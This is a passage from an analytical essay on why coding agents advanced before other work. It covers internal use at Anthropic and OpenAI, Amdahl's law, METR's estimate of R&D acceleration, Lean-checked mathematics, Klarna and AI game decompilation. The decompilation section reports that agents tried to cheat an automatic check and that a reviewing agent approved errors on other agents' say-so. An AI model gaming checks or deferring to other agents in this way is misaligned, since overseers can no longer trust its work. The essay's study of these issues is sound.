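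Patel's comparison with hiring has a weakness too. Companies have recruiters, standard contracts and long experience managing people, and they can hold an employee responsible for bad work. Most had nothing comparable for agents, so a capable agent could still have been harder to introduce than a new employee.

Better evidence would come from cases where only one of the two explanations can apply:

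| What to observe | If slow adoption is the problem | If missing ability is the problem | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen users who don't need anyone's approval | They delegate about as much as programmers do | They try agents and give up | Patel tried repeatedly to use models on his transcripts, but still hired people |
| Different professions at companies that already have the tools | The gap closes as people get used to them | The gap remains until the models improve | Engineers got 26.8% of their OpenAI text from Codex, and legal staff 1.9% |
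| Tests on real office work | Agents do well, but few people use them | Agents do badly | None of the six models in Hong's test met Epoch AI's standard for an employee |
| Use after a better model comes out | It grows steadily | It jumps in the fields where the model improved | Long stretches of work in Claude Code grew smoothly |

The first three rows support missing ability more than slow adoption, but none is conclusive. Patel is one person, and Codex began as a programmers' tool, so legal staff may have had little reason to open it. Epoch's standard may be stricter than many jobs require. The smooth growth in the last row supports slow adoption, but only within coding.

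A fairer test would be to give self-employed lawyers and accountants a suitable agent for several months, with help setting it up. They wouldn't need a company's permission, and they would know their own work well enough to judge the results. If they kept giving it whole tasks, slow adoption would probably explain much of the gap. If they gave up because correcting the agent took longer than doing the work themselves, the agent's limited ability would be the main obstacle.

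## The case that AI companies built what they needed themselves

Much of the work at an AI company is programming, so these companies had their own use for coding agents before they had any to sell. Coding may have come first because they put more effort into automating it than into automating other kinds of work. Programming was easier to automate because code is text, tests can check it, and public examples were available, but companies still had to choose to build the training environments and the products.

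### Why a company would choose coding

One motive was to speed up the companies' own research. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it is "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves". If this goes far enough, an AI system could design and develop its own successor without people, which Anthropic calls recursive self-improvement. The company says this hasn't happened yet and isn't inevitable. Anthropic wrote this in 2026, after coding agents had succeeded, so the statement is better evidence of what the company wants now than of what it wanted when it began.

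Money was another motive. Hassan and colleagues point out that software engineers are so well paid that even a modest gain in their productivity is worth a lot. A tool that saves 5% of an engineer's time is worth up to $10,000 a year to her employer if she costs $200,000 a year, but only up to $2,500 for a clerk who costs $50,000. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, makes a similar argument to customers. *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he advised companies worried about the price to compare Claude Code with the cost of an engineer rather than with a $20-a-month coding assistant. Hassan and colleagues add that AI companies have been buying makers of programming tools to get feedback from the tools' users, which can help train the next model.

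The companies could also test a coding product on their own staff every day. Dario Amodei told Patel that Anthropic had many hundreds of employees who resembled outside customers in at least some ways. These employees could report a problem quickly, and the company could fix it in the product or in the next model. Amodei said this was why Anthropic launched a coding product and not a pharmaceutical company, although his background is in biology.

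Each motive would also have favoured other work:

| Motive | Other work it should have favoured |
|---|---|
| Faster AI research | Planning experiments and interpreting results |
| Customers with expensive staff | Law, medicine and finance |
| Daily testing by the company's own staff | Chatbots, search and office documents |

Coding is unusual in fitting all three motives. An AI company's lawyers could test a legal agent, but they are few and their work does little to improve the next model. All three already existed in 2021, however, so they can't explain on their own why coding agents took off in 2025.

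### How Claude Code began

Amodei's account of Claude Code provides some of that help. Anthropic already had models that were good at coding, he said, and around the start of 2025 he decided they could bring "nontrivial acceleration of your own research". Staff needed a way to connect the models to their work, so he encouraged them to experiment, without requiring anyone to use a particular tool. Claude Code, which he thinks was originally called Claude CLI (for "command-line interface"), spread quickly inside the company. Amodei noticed how many people were using it and suggested releasing it.

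Cherny remembers it similarly. He told Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, that "somewhere around a year ago" his team thought the model had become powerful enough for a different kind of coding. They tried the tool internally and it "just immediately took off". Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, so on these dates the internal trial lasted only a few weeks. Both men were speaking a year later, and the first version may well have been older than they suggest.

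The order of events matters more than the exact date. Anthropic's models were good at coding before the company built the tool, and staff used it before customers could buy it. But neither man says how many employees used it before the release, and their chief executive encouraged them.

OpenAI's engineers also use their own agent, Codex. In a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, the Codex team said that it had trained its model beyond contest problems so that it could do real software engineering, and that OpenAI developers used it to fix bugs and add features. Nolan quotes a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who no longer writes any code by hand. These accounts show that OpenAI uses Codex internally, but not that Codex began as an internal tool. Google has released a coding agent called Jules, but the release alone doesn't show why Google built it. There is therefore good evidence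 of an internal tool becoming a product only at Anthropic.

### The loop

AI companies can use coding agents to develop better coding agents faster. Suppose a research team wants to try a new training method. If an agent writes the code in an hour instead of a week, the team can run the experiment sooner. If the method works, the team uses it to train the next model, which may then be better at writing code for later experiments.

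Anthropic tests one part of this loop on each new model. It gives the model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original program was, and that real training runs don't speed up this much.

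The loop is also limited by the work that agents don't speed up. Programmers know this as Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets. If coding is 40% of the work and becomes ten times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.56. A 100-day project would then take 64 days, because the 40 days of coding shrink to 4 and the other 60 days don't change. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would still take 60 days, a speed-up of only 1.67.

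The remaining 60 days might include choosing experiments, waiting for computers to run them, working out what the results mean and reviewing code. Cherny told the audience at a Fortune conference that Anthropic's bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing it, and then to security and keeping the code easy to maintain. A team of Claude agents now reviews the company's pull requests before a person approves them, and Cherny said they catch "pretty much every bug". But when Anthropic looked back at past failures of its chatbot, it found that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. Those bugs had already got past the company's engineers, so they were probably harder to spot than most, but they were also the ones that did damage.

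Agents are also beginning to do some of the research. Anthropic gave a group of them the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, with about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

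Choosing what to do next is harder to automate. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a person had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude models to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the person's 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. This was an easy standard to beat, since the person had chosen poorly in every case. In another 127 moments, when the person had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

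### Did the loop give coding its lead?

Patel raised a good objection to the loop. If coding agents greatly speed up AI research, the company with the best agent should pull steadily ahead, but the leading companies kept overtaking one another every few months. Amodei answered that the effect had only just become noticeable. In early 2026 he put the total speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier, when it was too little to matter. If coding is 40% of the work, a 15–20% speed-up means coding itself had become only about 1.5 to 1.7 times faster.

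His answer may defend the loop as a forecast, but it weakens the loop as an explanation of why coding came first. In mid-2025, months after Claude Code went on sale, coding models were speeding up research by only about 5%, by Amodei's estimate. So the loop can have contributed very little to coding's early lead. The companies may still have worked harder on coding because they expected it to help their research later.

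### What Anthropic measured in 2026

By 2026 the effects inside Anthropic were large, though they are hard to measure well.

| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by Claude | Over 80% of merged code in May, compared with low single digits before February 2025 | Counts lines, whatever they are worth |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter | Also counts lines |
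| Output with Mythos Preview compared with no AI | About 4 times as much, by the median estimate of 130 research staff in March | People are poor judges of their own productivity |
| Research and development led by Claude | 26% in August, compared with under 1% in February | Claude did the rating |

Estimates of Claude's share of the code differ even within the company. In January, Cherny said it was "pretty much 100%" across Anthropic, while a spokesperson told Nolan it was between 70% and 90%. In an October securities filing, the company put September's share at over 90%.

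Anthropic says that the eightfold rise in code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain. Amdahl's law helps to show why. The simple version of the law assumes that each project needs as much code as before. When coding becomes ten times faster in the example above, the team finishes 1.56 times as many projects and writes that much more code. Even instant coding would raise this only to 1.67 times. Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues more generally that faster coding can raise the amount of code only up to a limit if other work is a strict bottleneck. He says that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

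An eightfold rise therefore suggests that Anthropic's staff now write far more code per project, or do jobs they would once have skipped. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them. Nobody would have spent that long on the job, so the fixes, though useful, were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's normal work.

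The staff estimates are weak for a different reason. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and concluded that it gave little evidence about overall risk, because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to them. Anthropic also expects the true gain in March was somewhat below the fourfold estimate.

The 26% figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's internal records and messages and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. None of the work was fully autonomous, but the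 AI was at least collaborating with people in over 90% of it.

If Claude's 26% had taken no time and everything else had stayed the same, all the work together would have gone about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helped with most of the rest, or smaller, because work that Claude leads still takes time and supervision.

### An outside check

Researchers from METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Their main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

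Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but that this estimate is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

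METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. For example, if the pace had doubled from 1 to 2, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that the faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

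Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of the remaining evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the pace on messier work could be quite different.

Anthropic has a commercial reason to make its models look powerful, but it may have underestimated their effect on research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

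These findings make the research motive more believable, since coding agents do now seem to be speeding up AI research. They are much weaker evidence of how coding got ahead of other fields, because the acceleration METR measured began after October 2025, when programmers already had several agents to choose from. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

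### What the companies choose to train

AI companies' effort could have mattered more directly, by determining which skills models practised. Andrej Karpathy argued in 2025 that AI improves fastest at work it can check automatically. He refined this in an interview on 20 April at Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026). According to a transcript, Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), he now thought that a model's strengths depended on some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care".

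In a post on X, Karpathy (2026) wrote that revenue and market size determine what companies include in reinforcement learning. He was trying to explain why the same model could reorganize a program of 100,000 lines and yet advise someone to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, leaving the car behind. He said AI companies build many training environments for code because it is valuable. There are probably plenty of other tasks that a computer could check, he said, but companies haven't built environments for them because the skills wouldn't be very useful. He was still not fully satisfied with this explanation.

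Karpathy's example was chess, which OpenAI's models played much better with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5. He said that somebody at OpenAI had added a huge amount of chess data to the pretraining, whereas many people attributed the improvement to general progress. He had read about the added data online and wasn't reporting it from his own work. If the account is right, a company's choice of data can produce a skill much sooner than general progress would.

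*Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), on Karpathy's blog, gives a formula for the same idea, in which a model's unusual strength at a task roughly equals verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value. An AI model wrote the summary from his talk and earlier posts, and he published it after reading it. Multiplying the factors implies that a task needs all four. A game that nobody pays for may get little training even if it is easy to check, and a valuable task may improve slowly if nobody can check the answers.

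But the four factors aren't independent. Companies give more attention to valuable tasks, so economic value partly counts twice. They also have good reason to concentrate on tasks they can check, because training on those is more likely to work. If a company chose coding because tests made it easy to train models on, its attention was partly a result of the tests. Attention explains more when several kinds of work are about equally easy to check and the company trains on only one.

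### Did effort come before success?

If the companies' effort was the main cause, they should have chosen coding before they knew it would work. Asked in early 2026 what had changed over the previous three years, Amodei said that AI had improved roughly as he expected, but "I don't know that I would’ve predicted the specific direction of code." That would be odd if Anthropic had planned from early on for coding to come first. He had also said in 2025 that the company "focused on coding", but both statements can be true if the focus came after the first good results.

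AI companies had early results in coding to follow. Code completion was popular before anybody had a reliable agent, and Anthropic's models were good at coding before Amodei encouraged staff to build on them. Cognition's experience with Devin in 2024 also suggests that wanting a coding agent wasn't enough to produce one.

AI companies also wanted to succeed in chat, search and customer service. Chatbots did succeed, and OpenAI and Anthropic employees could test them as easily as coding tools. But Amodei told Patel that making a chatbot smarter no longer helped the average consumer much. A programmer, by contrast, can give a better model a longer task. So once models could do some useful coding, companies had more to gain from making them better at it than from making chatbots smarter.

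Revenue figures don't show which came first. Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue rose from about $1 billion to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025, the year it released Claude Code. This growth gave the company a strong reason to invest more in coding. But revenue had also grown about tenfold the year before, without Claude Code, so the product can't be credited with all of the 2025 growth.

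Most likely, models showed early promise at coding, the companies worked harder on it because they could use and sell the results, and this increased coding's lead. The best evidence would be a record of how much each company spent on training models for coding and for other work each year from 2021. If spending on coding rose sharply before the models were any good at it, the companies' own needs would explain more of coding's lead.

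## Telling the causes apart: coding compared with mathematics, customer service and other work

Coding had all five advantages, so its success doesn't favor any one explanation over the others. Other kinds of work had only some of them, which makes those cases more useful for telling the causes apart. For example, if automatic checks were what mattered, AI progress in mathematics should also have come early, even though hardly anyone makes money from theorems.

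The ratings in this table are rough judgements:

| Work | Automatic check | Text and undoable steps | Public record | Ready users | AI companies' own interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Yes, where a project has tests | Yes | Huge, with requests linked to changes | Yes | Strong |
| Mathematics | Yes, for proofs written in a language a computer can check | Yes | Many papers, but few proofs in such a language | Few people and little money | Strong |
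| Customer service | No, since a closed chat may hide an unsolved problem | Mostly, but a wrong answer may reach the customer at once | Large but private | Yes, because support staff are expensive | Weak |
| Legal drafting | No | Yes, until both sides sign | Mostly private | Mixed, partly because of licensing | Weak |
| Data analysis | Partly, since a program can run and still give a wrong answer | Yes | Large for the programs, small for the reasoning behind them | Yes, as many analysts can program | Strong |

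If one of these columns were the whole explanation, the work with a good rating in that column should have gone to AI early and the rest late:

| Work | Checks | Text and undo | Records | Users | Companies' interest | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Early | Early | Early | Early | Early | Programmers delegated whole tasks from 2025 |
| Mathematics | Early | Early | Between | Late | Early | AI solved famous open problems in 2026 |
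| Customer service | Late | Between | Late | Early | Late | AI took most chats at one large company in 2024 |
| Legal drafting | Late | Early | Late | Between | Late | AI is still mostly an assistant |
| Data analysis | Between | Early | Between | Early | Early | Business intelligence made up at most a few percent of agents' tool calls |

The availability of automatic checks is the explanation that fits best, since it clearly fails only for customer service. But five kinds of work are too few to settle much. "Early" can also refer to either capability or adoption, since AI may be able to do a job that few people give it, or people may give it a job before it can do it well.

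Data analysis could have been the most useful comparison, because it shares almost everything with coding except a ready-made check. Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent for the average order value, and the agent writes a program that runs without errors and returns 62 euros. If the program wrongly included cancelled orders, nothing would alert the owner to the mistake. If checks matter most, data analysis should therefore lag behind coding, and it seems to. However, analysts do much of their work by writing programs, and Anthropic's study may have counted some of that as software engineering, so the gap could partly result from how the work was labelled.

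### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians normally check a proof by reading it. In Lean, a programming language that Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, the author writes the theorem and its proof as code so that a computer can check the proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that a small program at the centre of Lean, called the kernel, checks every proof. The kernel accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms, a definition or something the kernel has already checked.

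For example, a Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even begins by writing them as 2a and 2b, because an even number is twice some whole number. It then uses a rule of arithmetic from Lean's library to rewrite their sum as 2(a + b), and gives a + b as the whole number that the definition requires. If the proof gave a + b + 1 by mistake, the kernel would have to confirm that 2a + 2b equals 2(a + b + 1). These aren't equal, so the proof would fail with an error message. An AI model can use this message to try again, much as a coding agent does after a failed test.

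The finished proof covers every pair of even numbers, so the remaining risk is that the theorem is worded wrongly. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean also allows zero, which makes it false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The false statement still compiles, though no proof of it would.

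A correct proof can also prove something less interesting than the paper's main result, which is the same danger as with a thin test suite. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers written by an internal model, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena found that in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI had never said otherwise.

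### Mathematics advanced without a mass market

The most famous result of 2026 was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains the hypothesis, which is that all the zeros of the zeta function, a function that encodes the prime numbers, lie on one line, apart from some trivial ones. This gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value.

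On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct the next day. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, which was already in Lean's shared library, Mathlib, where experts had examined it. Several independently written checkers had also accepted the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that one of them went through 1,484,729 separate definitions and results without finding an error.

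Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. At a page a minute for eight hours a day, reading that many would take over 500 days, so nobody could have checked the proof that way. On the same day, a colleague posted a human mathematician's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, and within hours readers using AI had found problems in it.

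Alpöge had guided Claude for months, so the proof isn't an example of a model completing a task on its own. OpenAI's October results are closer to that, since most of them took a single prompt. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model was given about 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372, of which 63% were full solutions.

This happened without a market like the one for software. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász writes that his colleagues have often struggled to justify pure mathematics to the public and to funders. Mathematicians weren't especially welcoming users either. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration on the AI companies' push into mathematics by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the subject's highest honours.

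The AI companies were very interested in mathematics, however. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists projects by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta within a few months of one another. In *Beyond the theorem economy* (2026), the former mathematician David Bessis recalls that in April 2026 he imagined an AI company spending "a few billion dollars of compute" on a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. So mathematics shows that AI can advance without many paying users, but not that it can advance without the companies' effort. Mathematics met both of Karpathy's conditions, that a task is verifiable and that "labs care".

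Mathematics also casts some doubt on the explanation from records. Mathlib has about 2.5 million lines, according to Hales. If a line averages a dozen tokens, that is 30 million tokens, less than a hundred-thousandth of the 4.9 trillion in the code collection The Stack v3. Models didn't need an enormous record in Lean itself, although they had presumably learned a lot from ordinary code and mathematics papers. They can also now generate more Lean themselves. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is five times as long as Mathlib.

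It is less certain that Lean made the models good at mathematics. More than half of OpenAI's papers came without Lean code. The company may have trained the model on Lean proofs, on problems with known answers, or on something else. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complains that OpenAI revealed so little about its method that the system could be a step towards general intelligence or just a clever use of Lean. All three papers that OpenAI had withdrawn by November, because of a sign error, lacked Lean code. We would expect this if Lean is good at catching mistakes, but it isn't evidence of how the model learned.

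### Customer service had a head start

After coding, customer service has the strongest claim to being the first domain of agentic AI automation. By February 2024, a year before Claude Code, an assistant running on OpenAI's technology was answering customers of the payments company Klarna. According to Customer Experience Dive, the assistant handled two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats in its first month, or 2.3 million conversations, and resolved them in under two minutes on average.

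Karpathy gave good reasons to expect this in his October 2025 interview with Patel. A call-centre employee does a series of short, similar tasks. She talks to a customer for perhaps ten minutes and changes some entries in a database. The work is entirely digital, and she needs to know little beyond the database and what the customer tells her. He contrasted this with radiology, a "messy, complicated profession" that had kept growing even though computers had become very good at reading scans.

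He imagined AI handling 80% of the volume, while people dealt with the other 20% and each supervised a team of perhaps five AIs. He also thought companies might rehire some of their staff after a year or two.

Klarna had already partly reversed course by then, adding human support without giving up on automation. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost, and that "what you end up having is lower quality", as Fortune (2025) reported. Klarna began a pilot with a new group of human staff, partly to replace workers at outside contractors, while the chatbot still handled two-thirds of inquiries. According to Sacra's investor summary, *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, by early 2026 Klarna put the assistant's work at the equivalent of more than 850 full-time employees.

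These figures don't measure how many customers had their problem solved without a person. As CX Today points out, a customer can get a quick answer and still need an exception that only somebody with authority can grant. Klarna reported 25% fewer repeat issues, which suggests that the assistant solved more problems the first time, though some customers may also have given up. All the numbers come from one company, which had told investors and the press that it was "AI-first".

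The lack of an automatic check on quality didn't stop Klarna from using AI. The company could count chats, minutes and costs from the first day, but it took longer to discover that some of the work wasn't good enough, probably because it had no such check. AI agents are also inconsistent. Zhu and Cai cite τ-bench, a test of simulated service tasks, in which agents that sometimes succeeded were much less reliable when they had to succeed every time. An agent that handles a type of request correctly 90% of the time has a 43% chance of getting eight such requests right in a row.

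Judged by date and volume, customer service was arguably the first kind of office work that companies handed to general-purpose models on a large scale. Coding came first only if the comparison is limited to open-ended work, where nobody sets the steps beforehand. This condition is reasonable, since Karpathy expected early automation in call centres because the work is short, repetitive and closed. But someone mainly interested in which employees AI replaced first could reasonably put customer service ahead.

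The two fields also developed differently afterwards. On METR's measure, coding agents went from tasks of about an hour in early 2025 to tasks of about a week in late 2026. The same share of Klarna's chats went to AI in mid-2025 as in early 2024. These are different measurements, and Klarna's assistant may have started answering harder questions without its share changing, but Klarna's figures show no jump like the one in coding.

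### Rebuilding old video games

Mathematics and customer service differ from coding in many ways at once. A software project allows a closer comparison, because the people, tools and most of the models stayed the same while the method of checking the work changed.

Video games reach players as machine code, which a processor can run but people can hardly read. Decompilation means working backwards from it to source code that a programmer could have written. In the strictest version, matching decompilation, the new source code has to compile to the same bytes as the original game. Suppose an agent is rebuilding the function that reduces a player's health after a hit. It writes a few lines, compiles them with the original compiler and compares the result with the game's bytes. If it stored the health in the wrong type of number, some bytes will usually differ, and it can try again.

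Volunteers used to need years to reverse-engineer a moderately sized game. Their motives included finding glitches, making games run on new machines, preserving old code and enjoying the challenge, according to Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*. In October 2026 the hobbyists' site decomp.dev announced that it would close because AI had made the work so easy that the community had broken down. The site displayed how much of each game was finished, and its administrator complained that some people were using up tokens just "to make number go up".

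The programmer Maurice Heumann ran something close to an experiment on a first-person shooter, which Tom's Hardware identified as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* from 2009. In *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, Heumann (2026) says he began with three agents rebuilding the game and a fourth reviewing their work. After a month they had decompiled about 80% of it. The game started, showed its menu and loaded maps, and the code was easy to read.

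Much of it was also wrong. The agents had used incorrect data types, invented some logic and left out other parts. The reviewing agent missed these errors, partly because nobody had defined what counted as correct. When another agent's comment justified a departure from the original, the reviewer also often accepted the justification without checking the game.

Heumann then added an automatic check that compared each function with the original and passed or failed it. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports that the agents tried to cheat the check at first. By October, after three months in all, 99% of the functions were present and 83% matched the original byte for byte.

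This is good evidence that a check helps agents while they work, apart from its value in training, but it isn't a controlled experiment. The agents had two more months after getting the check, Heumann used several models, and the project grew to 17 agents, according to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*. We also don't know what share of functions would have matched at the end of the first month, so there is no exact baseline. More time alone probably wouldn't have fixed the early code, because by Heumann's description the reviewer was approving the errors.

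The check can't explain why this happened in 2026, because volunteers had been comparing bytes for years. TechSpot adds that volunteers had already spent five or six years on many of the games in the news, work that AI largely finished, and that the tools for taking programs apart had matured. The models had also improved. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the challenges in a reverse-engineering benchmark on the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

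That benchmark also limits what the games can show about demand. Hobbyists rebuilt them with little prospect of making money, but OpenAI evidently cared enough about reverse engineering to measure it, and the skill has commercial uses, such as understanding a bank's old programs. Although there was no commercial push to apply the skill to games, there may have been one to develop it.

### Why 2025 and not 2021?

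Text, public code, willing programmers and paying customers were largely in place by 2021. Large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can run and check came later. In July 2025 Wei said reinforcement learning "finally works in a general sense". The timing fits the spread of coding agents well, but several other things changed over the same years.

One was the size of models. GPT-4 was much larger than the models behind the first Copilot, and the extra knowledge probably helped. In October 2025, however, Karpathy told Patel he thought the leading models had been getting smaller. Companies, he said, had found better uses for their computing budgets than ever larger pretraining, and were making up the difference with reinforcement learning and other later stages. Outsiders can't confirm this, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the size of their models.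 If he was right, size is a poor explanation for what happened in 2025, although it may have been essential earlier.

Models could also take in more text at once. An agent has to keep track of a bug report, several files and its own earlier steps, and early models had little room for these. But more room doesn't guarantee better work. Heumann's agents lost focus as their context filled up, so he had them reread a document with their goal and instructions every hour. He also had them condense their context when it was 42% full instead of the usual 90%, to save tokens and clear out information they no longer needed. Longer context was probably necessary for long tasks, but by 2026 context length no longer seems to have been the main limit.

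Better tools are a stronger rival explanation. In the 2024 SWE-agent experiment, a better interface greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's score without any extra training, but the model still failed on more than 80% of the problems. By 2026 Heumann found that the choice of software around the model "barely mattered". Models seem to have learned much of the skill of using a command line, and reinforcement learning on executable tasks is one way to teach it. Better tool use is therefore partly a result of the new training.

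Zhu and Cai distinguish three kinds of progress that people often lump together as "autonomy": choosing better actions, having more actions available, and being better able to verify and contain them. Claude Code gave the models programmers used more actions, and training on tests presumably improved the models' choice of actions. Programmers could already verify and contain those actions with test suites and version control. On this view, the first two kinds of progress caught up with the third in 2025.

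Mathematics provides a partial test because it has different users and a much smaller market. Lean had existed since 2013 and a separate mathematical library since 2017. Lean's checker is newer than programmers' tests, but it too was available years before AI made much use of it. Hales dates that change to almost the same time as the one in coding. In September 2025 the start-up Math Inc. used AI to translate a proof of the prime number theorem into Lean, but people had to help whenever it got stuck. A year later, Anthropic's system produced its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which has 500,000 lines, had taken people about 20 years of work. AI tends to write long proofs, so line counts overstate its productivity. Math Inc. later cut one of its proofs from about 500,000 lines to 200,000.

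AI took off in coding and mathematics within about a year of each other, although the two fields have very different markets and had long had automatic ways to check work. The timing suggests a common cause, and training on checkable work is the best candidate. Better general-purpose models are another, but they should have helped customer service too, and Klarna's figures show no comparable change in 2025. Those figures are only one company's chat statistics, so they are weak evidence for ruling out that explanation.

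Even if the new training explains the timing, it may not have contributed more than the older advantages. Reinforcement learning could not work until pretraining on public code had made some successful attempts possible. The change may also have been broader than reinforcement learning. In the Agent-RLVR experiment, a model that only imitated attempts that had passed the tests did almost as well as one that also learned from the failures. It is safer to say that companies began to train on large amounts of work that tests had checked.

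### Ability and deployment

AI's ability in a field and its deployment there do not always match. In mathematics, models can solve problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, but there is hardly a market for the answers. At Klarna, AI took over most customer service chats at a time when, according to the chief executive, the quality was too low.

Automatic checks are the best-supported explanation of agents' ability. Coding, mathematics and game reconstruction all had them, and Heumann's agents went wrong without one. Public records are the next best-supported explanation, although the example of Lean suggests that these records can come largely from neighbouring fields.

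Users' readiness, whether steps can be undone, and the harm a mistake would do explain deployment more than ability. Klarna could use AI in customer service without a reliable way to check its answers because the chats were short and difficult ones could be passed to a person. With today's models, text seems necessary for both ability and deployment, but it isn't sufficient, since legal drafting has plenty of text and still lags behind coding.

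The effort AI companies put into a field is the hardest cause to separate from the others. The companies had good reason to concentrate on work they could check, so they put effort into coding and mathematics, which are both easy to check. To separate the effects of effort and ease of checking, we would need a kind of work that is easy to check but that AI companies have ignored, or one that is hard to check but on which they have spent heavily. Game reconstruction is an uncertain example of the first kind, because models could have learned the skill from training on other code or on computer security.

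Tests also affect both ability and deployment. They help to train the model, and they give people a reason to accept its work. In an extreme case of the second effect, mathematicians accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody had read. Once large numbers of programmers were using agents, deployment began to affect ability as well. Their subscriptions paid for more training, and companies learned from their complaints what to fix. From 2025 onwards, coding's lead in ability was therefore partly due to its lead in use, and figures from 2026 can't show how large either lead would have been without the other.

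## Does ability trained on code carry over to other work?

If training on code also makes models better at law or accounting, agents should reach those fields later, even without an automatic way to check legal advice. Coding could stay ahead for as long as it remains easier to check if this carry-over is weak.

### Amodei, Patel and the "growing chasm"

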